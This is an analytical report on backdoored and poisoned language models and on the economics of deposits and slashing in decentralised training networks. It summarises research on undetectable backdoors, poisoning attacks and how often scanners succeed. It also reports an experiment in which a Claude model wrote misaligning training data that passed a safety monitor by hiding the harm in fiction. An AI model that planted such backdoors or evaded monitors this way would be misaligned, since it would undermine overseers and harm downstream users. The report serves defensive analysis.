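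The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two training procedures. The honest procedure produces an ordinary model, while the dishonest one produces a model and a secret key, which its owner can use to alter any input slightly so that the model changes its answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure produced the model. "Efficient" excludes methods that work in principle but take impossibly long, such as trying every key.

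The strength of this guarantee depends on what the tester can see. Testers can't find a black-box undetectable backdoor by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs, and they can't find a white-box undetectable one even by inspecting the weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The trainer adds a component that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature on it. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model's answer. Testers without the signing key would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, an assumption that the signatures securing blockchains also depend on. Someone who inspected the weights might notice the added component, because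 this construction does not hide it.

Their white-box constructions cover only simple networks with one hidden layer. In one construction, the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the last layer. A dishonest trainer draws the random weights from a distribution with a secret repeating pattern. Adding the key to an input then reverses the model's decision. Even a tester who has the training data and the random numbers would have to solve problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, to tell these weights from honest ones, and cryptographers believe those problems are infeasible.

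Training a large language model normally adjusts the weights in all of its many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive repeated gradient updates. Their theorem rules out a general test that would certify any finished model as clean, but it doesn't show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable.

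Replaying the training can expose a signature checker added to the model, because adding one departs from the declared procedure and an honest replay produces different weights. Tampered random weights are harder to catch this way, because the trainer otherwise follows the procedure. If the trainer supplies the random numbers, a replay that uses them will reproduce the backdoor and pass.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the randomness, that the provider prove it was sampled properly, or that several servers generate it together. In OVIG, the system Su and colleagues designed, the customer's published task already fixes the randomness. But the remedy works only when the provider supplies only computing power. A customer who also hires the provider to design the training has no independent procedure to compare the training with.

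### Poisoned data is harder to disguise

Data suppliers have less control than dishonest trainers because they can't manipulate the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this limits what they can hide. The result applies to attackers who can plant a secret rule for recognising triggers only through the labels, or responses, attached to training examples.

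If 10,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model the rule, a defender with 10,000 labelled examples of their own can train a model the same way, and it will recognise the triggers about equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the defender can't train such a model, but the attack also fails because the victim's model can't learn the rule.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The attacked models learned to tell triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders reached 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by its own secret multiplier, and whether the list was a trigger depended on the remainder after dividing the total by 1,024. Neither the attacked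 models nor the defenders did better than guessing on new lists, although the attacked models had memorised many of their training examples.

This helps an investigator only after someone has found examples of the trigger. Kaneko notes that these usually come from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, or from analysis after an incident. In another experiment, the defender had no examples and used a search program to propose likely triggers. The search worked well when the trigger was a combination of up to eight short strings, and mostly failed with ten. But the program was told what the backdoor made the model write, which a real investigator might not know.

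The proof also doesn't cover suppliers who optimise the training inputs themselves, or trainers who write a backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who wrote backdoors into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind language models.

### What scanners catch

The mathematical results don't rule out scanners that catch many ordinary backdoors. Detection is still difficult because a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. Models memorise some of their training data, so Microsoft's scanner samples text from the model to look for pieces of the poisoned examples, then uses any it finds to reconstruct the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the scanner's results on models with 270 million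 to 14 billion weights.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's weights with how it changed those of clean models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests two methods that need no access to the weights. One feeds the model's output back in as the next prompt, and the other repeats the same prompt.

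| Method | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, on backdoors with a fixed output | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Comparing weights, corrected version | Every backdoored model in the test | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Feeding outputs back in | Triggers in 2.16% of attempts | 2 of 1,185 attempts on clean models |
| Repeating the same prompt | Triggers in 0.83% of attempts | 0 of 1,200 attempts on clean models |

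These rates are encouraging for a company deciding which models to examine more closely, but much too uncertain for automatic slashing. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13 clean models in Microsoft's test. The low false alarm rate for feeding outputs back in applies to each attempt, and a tester makes many. If errors are independent, 200 attempts on a clean model would produce at least one false alarm about 29% of the time.

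A scanner can also flag a model because of changes unrelated to poisoning. The original weight comparison flagged two of six clean models because their trainers had used a quarter of the usual learning rate. The corrected version adjusts for the overall size of the changes, but its threshold for one of the model families tested is still based on a single clean model.

Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false accusations if backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean models. It will flag about 9 backdoored models and 50 clean ones.

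Performance also depends heavily on the kind of trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which describes a US government research programme, reports that one scanner got a perfect score without any tuning in a second round of tests, where the triggers and outputs were fixed sentences of 5 to 20 words. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor that responds to meaning, namely an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor.

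A contributor can't easily contest a high score from a scanner. A working trigger is much better evidence, because anyone can try it. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes marked passages of text invisible to a model. Tests of the model's output found the backdoor directly when they included the trigger, but missed it otherwise.

A strange input that makes a model misbehave doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor. Ordinary models also make mistakes on slightly altered inputs, and an accuser could search for such an input and present it as a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their backdoors need far smaller alterations than natural mistakes typically do, so the size of the alteration may help distinguish the two in the classifiers they study. For a language model, an investigator would want to check whether a similar model trained without the suspect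 data reacts the same way to the input.

### Searching the data instead

An investigator could also search the training data for poison instead of examining the model, but there may be very little to find. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents containing about 420,000 tokens in total, while their largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. Across the 72 models they trained in that experiment, adding clean data did not noticeably weaken the attack. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, and the same was true in fine-tuning.

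That number doesn't hold for every attack. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes one that depends on the share of poisoned examples in the dataset rather than how many there are. It worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with twice as many of each. A network therefore can't set a fixed number of poisoned examples below which a contribution is always harmless.

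Automatic screening can read far more data than people can. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested it against a determined opponent. They told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model, meaning make it pursue or endorse harmful things, while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the harmful behaviour in fiction and role-play.

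The test was deliberately one-sided, and Anthropic has other defences besides this monitor. But contributors could practise in the same way against any screening rules a network published. Someone accused afterwards could then point out that the examples had passed the official check and looked like harmless stories.

A deeper problem with screening each contribution separately is that a contribution's effect can depend on what other people submit. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained only on them kept answering ordinary questions in English. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the trained copy answered in German 72%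 of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German, and it tends to connect German with the task of writing lists. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't call for German, which leaves the name. More training didn't explain the result, since 20 times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German at most 4% of the time. (The pattern isn't universal. A different model learned the behaviour from 100,000 poisoned lists alone.)

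### Which contribution caused it?

The most direct way to find the cause is to retrain the model without the suspect's data and see whether the backdoor disappears. This requires another training run for each suspect, and it can implicate the wrong people or nobody.

Suppose Alice supplied the 5,000 poisoned lists and Bob supplied the 100,000 clean ones. The backdoor appears only if the model is trained on both sets. Removing each person's data in turn and checking whether the backdoor disappears would therefore implicate Alice and Bob equally, although Bob did nothing wrong. Testing Alice's data on its own would clear her, because it produces no backdoor without Bob's.

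Suppose one attacker uses two accounts to submit 250 poisoned documents each, with the same trigger. Souly and colleagues found that both 250 and 500 documents were enough to create a backdoor, so removing either account's documents would probably leave the backdoor working, and each account would look innocent when tested alone. The investigator would have to test combinations of accounts, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of accounts.

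Influence estimation tries to avoid retraining. It asks how much each training example pushed the model towards the bad output. If gᵢ is the gradient for example i and h is the gradient for the bad output, one update on example i changes the error on the bad output by approximately

−ε(gᵢ · h)

where ε is the learning rate, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. In a model with two weights, suppose that gᵢ = (2, −1), h = (3, 1) and ε = 0.01. The product is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, so the error falls by about 0.05. A lower error means that the model has become more likely to produce the bad output. An investigator can add up these effects over the course of training and rank the examples.

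The approximation treats each update separately, so it may miss effects that arise only from a combination of examples. It also works best when the training example and the bad output have something obvious in common. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) examines a harder case, emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The paper compares the gradients of the insecure-code examples with those of the harmful answers to test whether the two are detectably connected.

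Even a reliable ranking would measure influence, not wrongdoing. For instance, a medical textbook may strongly influence a model's answer about poisons. The ranking is more useful for deciding which examples to read first.

### Who supplied it?

Of the four points, the supplier's identity is the easiest to establish if the network prepares for it. Each supplier can sign a fingerprint of their data before training, and the customer can record which batches the model trained on and when. If someone later finds the poisoned example, its fingerprint identifies the account that signed it. The signature also protects honest suppliers, because a customer can't add poison to a batch afterwards and blame the person who sent it.

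These records show who submitted the data, but not who wrote it. Souly and colleagues point out that developers collect pretraining data from the public web, where attackers can change pages. A supplier who passes on such a page has signed for data that someone else poisoned. A network could hold suppliers responsible for everything they sign, as shops are often liable for faulty goods they didn't make. Suppliers would then have a reason to check their sources, but Balcells Obeso and colleagues' experiment suggests that they might check carefully and still miss the poison.

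It may also be unclear which examples are poisoned, even when everyone knows the trigger. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the trigger was the name Michael, which would appear in thousands of harmless texts in any large dataset. An attacker could also choose a phrase that a particular competitor uses often, to cast suspicion on that competitor.

In federated learning, a signature can identify the sender of a suspicious update but doesn't reveal the private examples behind it.

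### Rejecting whatever looks unusual

Some training systems limit how much any one participant can affect the model, without trying to identify a culprit. Suppose five participants propose changing a weight by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 40 units. The average change is 9.6, mostly because of the last participant. If the software uses the median instead, the change is 2, and the extreme value has little effect. Other systems discard the largest and smallest proposals, or leave out participants whose whole update points in an unusual direction.

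This is a sensible way to combine updates but a poor way to assign guilt. Suppose the participant who proposed 40 is the only clinic that treats a certain tropical disease, and the model does need a large change to recognise it. The software receives the same number whether it comes from this clinic or from a saboteur. Rejecting the update loses some useful information. Taking the clinic's deposit as well would discourage people with unusual data from contributing, even though their data may be what the model most needs.

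*DIFT* applies a similar idea to individual examples. It flags those with abnormal embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent its inputs. It then uses the flagged examples to remove the backdoor and continues training on the rest. Wrongly flagging an example means losing a little training data, which is far less serious than fining someone unfairly.

Attackers can also avoid standing out. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) studies poison spread thinly across the data of many benign participants. Existing defences failed because they were designed for a few malicious participants sending conspicuous updates, whereas here every update contained a little poison and looked much like the others. A network that slashed outliers would miss this attack and still penalise the clinic.

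### Deliberate or careless?

The participants in that study hadn't done anything on purpose. Validators can easily avoid equivocating, so Ethereum can slash them for it regardless of intent, but data suppliers have no precaution that simple.

A supplier can pass on a harmful trait through training data that shows no sign of it, even to someone who reads every example. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a model on number sequences written by another model that preferred owls, and the newly trained model came to prefer owls too. They found that misalignment can spread in the same way. The two models have to share the same starting point, which limits the risk. But many contributors use the same few open models, and a supplier who generated data with one of them could pass on a trait they had never noticed.

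An attempt to prevent a hidden behaviour may even create one. In inoculation prompting, developers add an explicit request for bad behaviour to the prompts in their training data, hoping the model will connect the behaviour with the request and behave well otherwise. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of gaming a test, all with such a prompt. Under that prompt, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, about the same as before training. When they mixed in clean examples with a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but did not increase under the normal one. A developer could produce this result by combining two harmless-looking datasets, without either supplier intending it.

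Intent sometimes leaves evidence. Messages between accounts, payments from a competitor, or a series of rejected submissions that gradually come closer to passing a filter would all be suspicious, but a smart contract can't evaluate such evidence.

A network can avoid having to prove poisoning by penalising conduct that is easier to check. For example, it can require suppliers to name their sources, keep the original files and disclose which model generated any synthetic text. If someone can prove that a supplier signed a false statement about any of these, the network has grounds for a penalty whether or not the data did any harm. Careless suppliers would lose a modest amount for breaking these rules, but a careful poisoner could avoid any penalty by following them all.

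### The proof may come too late

The best evidence of a backdoor is often an incident in which someone uses it. The incident shows the harmful behaviour, may reveal the trigger, and gives investigators something to search for in the signed training data. By Kaneko's result, investigators with enough examples of the trigger could also reconstruct the rule behind many poisoning attacks. With some backdoors, a single incident is enough to expose the key. In Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box constructions, anyone who sees an input before and after it is changed to activate the backdoor can find the key by subtracting one from the other.

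Attackers decide when to use a backdoor, so if deposits unlock after six months, an attacker can wait seven. Unlike a validator that signs conflicting messages, a poisoner may create no usable evidence until the attack. Locking deposits for as long as anyone uses the model would solve this in principle, but contributors would come to see the deposit as money already spent.

Evidence can also deteriorate over time. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. A customer who keeps updating a model may therefore erase the behaviour before anyone investigates. Somebody has to keep the original weights and training data, because a fingerprint on a blockchain can prove that a file is genuine but can't recover a lost one.

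Customers can't count on further training to make a model safe, either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but never changes under gradient updates. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of ordinary fine-tuning. A customer who tried fine-tuning might notice that it had no effect.

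Monitoring a model while people use it could shorten the delay. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple detectors used the internal activity of deliberately backdoored models to tell when the models were about to misbehave. When a harmful case was compared with a normal one, the detectors scored the harmful case higher more than 99% of the time. The experiments used controlled models, however, and an alarm would still come after the attacker had acted. It could still preserve the prompt that triggered the behaviour, which is what an investigator needs most.

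A network can also pay red teams to search for backdoor triggers before it returns the deposits. Finding one lets the network investigate while it still holds the supplier's deposit. If the red teams find nothing, the supplier gets the deposit back, and an attacker who has waited for this can then use the backdoor without risking the deposit.

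## How large must a deposit be if cheating is caught only sometimes?

If a network catches one cheat in ten, it has to take more than ten times the gain from each cheat it catches, or cheating will pay on average. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of law enforcement on this kind of reasoning. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, he assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. For someone who cares only about average returns, a penalty L deters if

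pL > G

where p is the probability of punishment and G is what the offender gains.

An authority can spend less on police and courts by halving p and doubling L, which leaves the average penalty unchanged. Taken to the extreme, this reasoning implies that it should hardly look for offenders and should impose ruinous penalties on the few it catches. Becker gives reasons not to go that far. Offenders seem to respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a harsher penalty, which in his theory means they like taking risks. Judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict.

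Severe penalties are also much more expensive to set up with deposits than with fines, because every contributor, including the honest ones, has to put up a deposit, while only convicted offenders pay a fine.

### The deposit formula

Su and colleagues adapt this reasoning to a compute provider that can lose its fee as well as its deposit, and that may be punished by mistake. Their formula uses these quantities:

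- R is the fee, and L is the amount slashed after a failed audit.
- C is the cost of doing the job honestly, and C′ is the cost when cheating.
- V is the private value of the cheat, such as what someone would pay for a backdoor.
- p is the probability that the audit catches the cheat, and f is the probability that it wrongly rejects an honest provider.

An honest provider can expect to earn

(1 − f)R − C − fL

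and a cheat can expect

(1 − p)(R + V) − C′ − pL

Honesty pays better if the first amount is larger than the second. Rearranging gives the smallest slash that works:

L > [(C − C′) + (1 − p)V] / (p − f) − R

The numerator is the saved cost plus the expected private gain. The denominator is p − f rather than p because honest providers sometimes lose their deposits too, so the deposit deters cheating only to the extent that cheating makes losing it more likely. The formula subtracts R because losing the fee is already a penalty. Su and colleagues also require the slash to cover at least the committee's fee for replaying the work.

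For their test job, they calculate a deposit of $2,436 if the committee replays 1% of the training, $493 for 5%, and $256 for 10%. Each amount equals about $24 divided by the share replayed, plus the committee's costs, and doesn't account for any private gain from cheating. These deposits might deter a provider who wants to save on computing, but they would not deter someone who has a buyer for a backdoor.

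### Three ways to cheat on a $120,000 job

Suppose a customer pays $120,000 for a job that costs an honest provider $100,000. The job has 100 equal stretches, and the committee replays ten of them, chosen at random after the provider has committed to its results. Su and colleagues suggest 0.005 as a cautious value for f, so an honest provider fails the audit once in 200 jobs.

**Skipping half the work.** This saves $50,000. The cheat escapes only if all ten replayed stretches come from the half it did properly, and the chance of that is

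50/100 × 49/99 × … × 41/91 ≈ 0.0006

so p is about 0.999. The formula gives 50,000/0.994 − 120,000, or about −$70,000. A negative answer means that the customer needs no deposit, because refusing to pay is enough. The cheat would spend $50,000 and almost certainly earn nothing. Skipping a single stretch doesn't pay either, since it saves $1,000 and carries a 10% chance of losing $120,000.

This depends on the customer paying afterwards. If the customer pays in advance and can't recover the money, a deposit of about $100,500 would have the same effect, even against a provider who did no work.

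**Tampering with one stretch.** Now suppose someone offers the provider $1 million to change the model, and the provider can do it within one stretch while training honestly for the rest. It saves nothing, but the committee has only a 10% chance of choosing that stretch. The formula gives

L > (0.9 × 1,000,000)/0.095 − 120,000 ≈ $9.35 million

The deposit has to be 78 times the fee. Without a deposit, the threat of losing the fee would deter cheating only when the private gain is no more than about $12,700.

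A deposit of this size also makes the job a bad deal for honest providers. On average, they would lose

0.005 × $9.35 million ≈ $46,800

per job to wrongful slashing, and end up about $27,000 out of pocket. They would turn the job down. A provider whose backdoor was worth $1.2 million, which is more than the customer had allowed for, would still expect to make about $150,000. So the deposit could drive away honest providers and leave only the most dangerous applicants. The customer would have to raise the fee to about $147,400 just for honest providers to break even.

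The network can reduce this problem by having different people replay a rejected stretch a second time, on different machines, before it slashes anyone. If the two checks make independent mistakes, the chance of wrongly failing both is 0.005 × 0.005, or 1 in 40,000, and an honest provider's average loss falls to about $220. But the mistakes may not be independent. If the limits are too strict for a job's unusual training method, every checker may reject the job.

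Graded penalties would also help. The network could take a small amount when a result is slightly outside the limits and the whole deposit when it is far outside. Ordinary shortcuts overshoot OVIG's limits by a factor of hundreds or more, so leniency on borderline results would probably give cheats little to exploit.

More auditing reduces the deposit much faster than it raises the cost of checking:

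| Stretches replayed, out of 100 | Deposit needed | Cost of replay for each checker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.35 million | $10,000 |
| 20 | $3.98 million | $20,000 |
| 50 | $0.89 million | $50,000 |
| 90 | None | $90,000 |

The table assumes that replaying a stretch costs as much as training it, and that f stays at 0.005, although f would tend to rise as the committee checks more. Even so, a customer worried about a $1 million backdoor would do better to have most of the job replayed than to look for a provider that can deposit $9 million.

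**Training on poisoned data.** A participant who trains exactly as declared on their own poisoned documents fails the audit only as often as an honest one would. This makes p equal to f, and the condition for honesty to pay,

(p − f)(R + L) > (C − C′) + (1 − p)V

becomes 0 > (1 − p)V if the poisoner saves no money. That is false for any positive gain, however large the deposit. Raising L to a billion dollars would hurt honest participants just as much as poisoners.

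Undetectable backdoors cause the same problem for tests of the finished model. Let p be the share of backdoored models that a test flags and f the share of clean models it flags. Under Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, no efficient test can make p − f more than negligible. If p − f were one in a billion, deterring a $1 million gain would take a deposit of about a quadrillion dollars.

Ordinary backdoors are easier to catch. If the customer runs a scanner before paying, and it catches 88% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, the required deposit is only about $25,000. In this example, a good test matters much more than a large deposit. However, a determined attacker would look for a backdoor that the scanner misses, which could bring p back down towards f.

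### Keeping the deposit until late faults appear

Su and colleagues' formula assumes that a cheat who is caught gains nothing from the attack. That makes sense if the audit takes place before the customer accepts the model. If a backdoor comes to light only because someone has used it, the attacker has already gained V and collected the fee. The deposit then has to satisfy

L > [(C − C′) + V] / (p − f)

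For a backdoor worth $1 million with a 10% chance of later discovery, the required deposit is about $10.5 million. Even if the network were certain to catch the culprit eventually, the deposit would have to exceed $1 million.

The network also has to hold the money for long enough. Suppose it keeps the $9.35 million deposit for two years, and the provider could have earned 5% a year on that money elsewhere. The provider gives up

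$9.35 million × 0.05 × 2 ≈ $0.94 million

which is nearly eight times the fee. Even one month costs about $39,000, almost twice the $20,000 profit on the job. The customer would have to cover this cost, because no honest provider would take the job otherwise.

Deposits can earn interest while they are locked, as Ethereum validators earn rewards on theirs. If the provider earned 4% on the deposit instead of the 5% available elsewhere, locking it up for two years would cost the provider about $187,000. That is much less than if the deposit earned nothing, but still more than the whole fee.

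Delaying pay is cheaper for the provider than a deposit. Holding back the $120,000 fee for two years costs the provider about $12,000 in lost interest, which leaves some profit. But the provider would have to cover $100,000 of expenses in the meantime, so a customer might hold back only a tenth of each fee. A provider that did 20 such jobs a year would then have $480,000 at risk after two years without paying a deposit. Newcomers would have little at risk, so they would have to start with jobs where they could do little damage.

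Alston and colleagues point out that companies already work more like this. Employers rarely fine staff and mostly use pay rises, bonuses and the threat of dismissal. Executives may also forfeit some rewards if dismissed. However, a manager can judge work after it is done, whereas the rules on a blockchain usually have to be set in advance.

Attackers can outwait delayed pay too, and it suits companies better than data labellers, many of whom need this week's wages this week.

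### Contributors with too little to lose

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies what happens when people can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the liability as $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest. Such people take too little care and engage in too many risky activities.

Shavell's problem differs slightly from Becker's. To deter a deliberate cheat, the expected penalty has to exceed the cheat's gain. But a careless contributor may save only a few hours by not checking a dataset, yet cause millions of dollars of damage. For that contributor to take enough care, the expected penalty has to reflect the harm.

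A deposit ensures that some money is available, but the contributor still can't lose more than the deposit. If the deposit is $50,000 and a backdoor could do $5 million of damage, the contributor has a reason to care about only the first $50,000.

Requiring a larger deposit keeps out people who would have been good contributors. Shavell makes this objection to minimum-asset rules, using the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of damage but has expected losses of only about $100,000 because accidents are unlikely. Requiring its owner to have $2 million excludes people who could have paid for the expected losses and might have run the plant safely. In AI training, a large deposit would exclude students, hobbyists with one graphics card, and speakers of less common languages whose data the model may badly need, while doing little to stop a rich saboteur.

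People who don't have the whole deposit could still take part if an insurer put up the money and charged a premium. Shavell found that people with few assets have little reason to buy full cover voluntarily, since much of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to pay themselves. In the example above, $70,000 of the $100,000 in cover is for losses the person couldn't have paid. So a network would probably have to make insurance compulsory.

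In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2005), Shavell explains that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it, and to weaken care if they can't. An insurer could inspect a data centre or ask a supplier for its original files, and charge careful customers less, but it can't do much of this for an anonymous account. If it pays whenever the network slashes an insured contributor, that contributor has nothing to lose by cheating.

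The insurer could cover only wrongful slashing. For the $9.35 million deposit, the premium would have to be at least $46,800 per job, more than twice the provider's profit, though a lower false rejection rate would reduce it. Someone would still have to decide which slashings were wrongful, and anyone who could do that reliably should be making the original slashing decisions.

Contributors could also pool their deposits. If 100 people put in $93,500 each, the network can take $9.35 million when any one of them cheats. But the cheat loses only $93,500 and the other 99 lose the rest, so pooling alone doesn't deter the cheat. Pooling works if the members know each other well enough to keep cheats out, or can make a cheat repay them. Similarly, Shavell argues that holding employers liable for their employees reduces risk to the degree that employers can control what their employees do.

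Using one deposit for several jobs is riskier still. Suppose a provider puts the same $9.35 million behind ten jobs and tampers with one stretch in each, for $1 million per job. It has a 65% chance of failing at least one audit, so the expected slash is about $6.1 million, which is less than the expected private gain of $9 million.

Shavell's analysis also suggests a way to get good behaviour from people who could never pay for all the harm they might cause. Under a negligence rule, anyone who takes proper care pays nothing, even if they cause harm. This gives a stronger incentive than making them pay for any harm they cause, because taking care removes the liability instead of only making it less likely. For data suppliers, proper care could mean obeying checkable rules about sources and synthetic text. A fairly small deposit might be enough to enforce these rules, provided the network checks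 often.

### Attackers who will pay the price

With a $9.35 million deposit, someone who tampers with one stretch has a 10% chance of losing the deposit and the fee, so the attack costs about $950,000 on average. A government that wants a backdoor in a widely used model, or a company that wants to ruin a competitor's model, might consider this cheap. Su and colleagues assume that everyone involved wants to maximise their payoff. The formula still applies to an attacker who cares about something other than money, but the network can't estimate that attacker's V.

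The formula is more useful in reverse here. For a given deposit, the largest gain it deters is

V = (p − f)(R + L)/(1 − p)

if the cheat saves no costs. In the tampering example, a $50,000 deposit deters gains of up to about $18,000. A network can publish that figure and tell customers not to rely on the deposit for anything more valuable. Against an attacker willing to pay more, it needs other protections, such as limiting each contributor's influence on the model or checking identities. Shavell adds that the threat of prison may deter people whose money isn't enough of a hostage, but it requires a legal system that can find them.

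Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), in *STAKESURE*, accept that an attacker may attack a blockchain even at a loss. They propose using slashed deposits to insure the people harmed, whereas existing systems generally destroy the money. A training network could do the same for its customers, although the damage from a backdoor would be much harder to assess than the value of stolen coins. The network would also need rules to prevent false claims.

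### When the deposit loses its value

Many networks take deposits in their own token. If the token's price fell by 60%, the $9.35 million deposit would be worth $3.74 million, and tampering for $1 million would pay about $530,000 more on average than honest work. The attack itself may cause the fall, since news of a backdoor could make both the model and the token less valuable. The penalty would then lose value before the network could collect it. An attacker could also profit by betting against the token before the attack.

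Fear of a crash may not be enough to keep token holders honest, although some people argue that it is. Deb and colleagues show why, using a version of the P + epsilon bribe. A successful attack makes the token lose its value for everyone, so a validator who expects one loses nothing more by taking even a very small bribe. Slashing penalises only those who took part, but Deb and colleagues' calculation assumes that an honest validator's deposit keeps its full value after the attack. If the token becomes worthless, slashing leaves validators no worse off than the honest ones.

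Networks can avoid much of this by taking deposits in a currency whose value doesn't depend on the model, such as a coin linked to the dollar. They could also ask contributors to add money when the token's price falls, though honest contributors would then have to pay more at a bad time. If the deposit is a fixed number of tokens, newcomers can no longer afford it when the price rises.

### Why the checkers might not check

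These calculations treat p as fixed, but it depends on whether checkers can make money by checking. Suppose a replay costs a checker $10,000 and the reward for exposing a cheat is $500,000. Checking pays only if at least 2% of jobs are fraudulent. If deposits deter every cheat, checkers lose $10,000 on each replay, so they stop checking and cheating becomes safe again. The forum post *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard* compares this problem, known as the verifier's dilemma, to paying police per crime solved, which would leave no police.

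In this simple model, fraud settles at around 2% of jobs. Raising the deposit doesn't change that, unless some of the extra money goes to the checkers. A larger deposit only lets checkers check less often before cheating becomes worthwhile. To reduce fraud, the network has to make checking cheaper or increase the reward for catching it.

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, attribute a Bitcoin split in July 2015 to the dilemma. Miners are supposed to check each other's blocks, but they earn nothing for doing so.

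Paying checkers a flat fee doesn't solve the problem either, because a checker can collect the fee and approve the work without running the replay. Committees like OVIG's are exposed to this, which is one reason Su and colleagues have to assume an honest majority. If lazy members cut the detection probability from 10% to 5%, the deposit in the tampering example rises from $9.35 million to about $21 million.

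Teutsch and Reitwießner's system, Truebit, ensures there are errors to find by occasionally ordering a provider to submit a wrong answer. For that task, it pays the provider for a wrong answer and penalises a right one. A checker who finds the planted error wins a jackpot. Checkers don't know which tasks contain planted errors, so they have a reason to examine them all.

The jackpot has to be large because planted errors are rare. Truebit would plant one in about a thousand tasks. At that rate, a checker who spends $10,000 on each replay needs a jackpot of more than $10 million to break even. With one planted error in 20 tasks, $200,000 would be enough. At either rate, the network has to collect about $10,000 per task to fund the jackpots. This is no cheaper than paying checkers directly, but it rewards only the checkers who actually replay the tasks.

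Such prizes attract cheats too. A provider could tell a friend which errors are planted, or one person could pose as several checkers. Teutsch and Reitwießner call the attraction of planted errors the system's "Achilles' heel". They try to make the timing of these errors look random and to discourage providers from revealing it.

In training, a network could plant a false checkpoint and keep the real one, so the customer's model isn't damaged. The false checkpoint would have to resemble real cheating, or checkers would learn to catch only the planted ones. Planted errors are less useful against poisoning, because the network can only plant kinds of poison it already knows.

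Other schemes test or score the checkers. Cao and colleagues use a "capture-the-flag" protocol to encourage checking in their training system. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes random attention tests for the validators of rollups, services that process transactions outside the main blockchain. *It Takes Two* (2024) uses peer prediction, which scores a checker's report by comparing it with another checker's. The scheme is meant to work even if nobody knows how common cheating is. As with jury votes, though, two lazy checkers can agree without looking at the work.

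### Paying for accusations

Rewards for catching cheats also encourage people to accuse the innocent. Suppose an accuser receives a reward b if the accusation succeeds and loses a deposit A if it fails. If the system wrongly upholds a false accusation with probability e, making one pays on average unless

A > eb/(1 − e)

If the reward is half of the $9.35 million deposit and the error rate is 0.5%, the accuser must deposit about $23,500. If a jury judges poisoning and convicts one innocent person in ten, the accuser's deposit rises to about $520,000. Few independent researchers could put up that much, even with good evidence of a backdoor. A smaller reward would lower the required deposit, but the reward still has to cover the cost of investigating. A tiny reward is enough on Ethereum because comparing two signatures takes almost no work.

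A large reward for the accuser also weakens the penalty. A cheat who expects to be caught can have a friend make the accusation first and recover half the deposit. The network should therefore count as the penalty only the part of the deposit that nobody gets back, so in this example it would need to roughly double the deposit.

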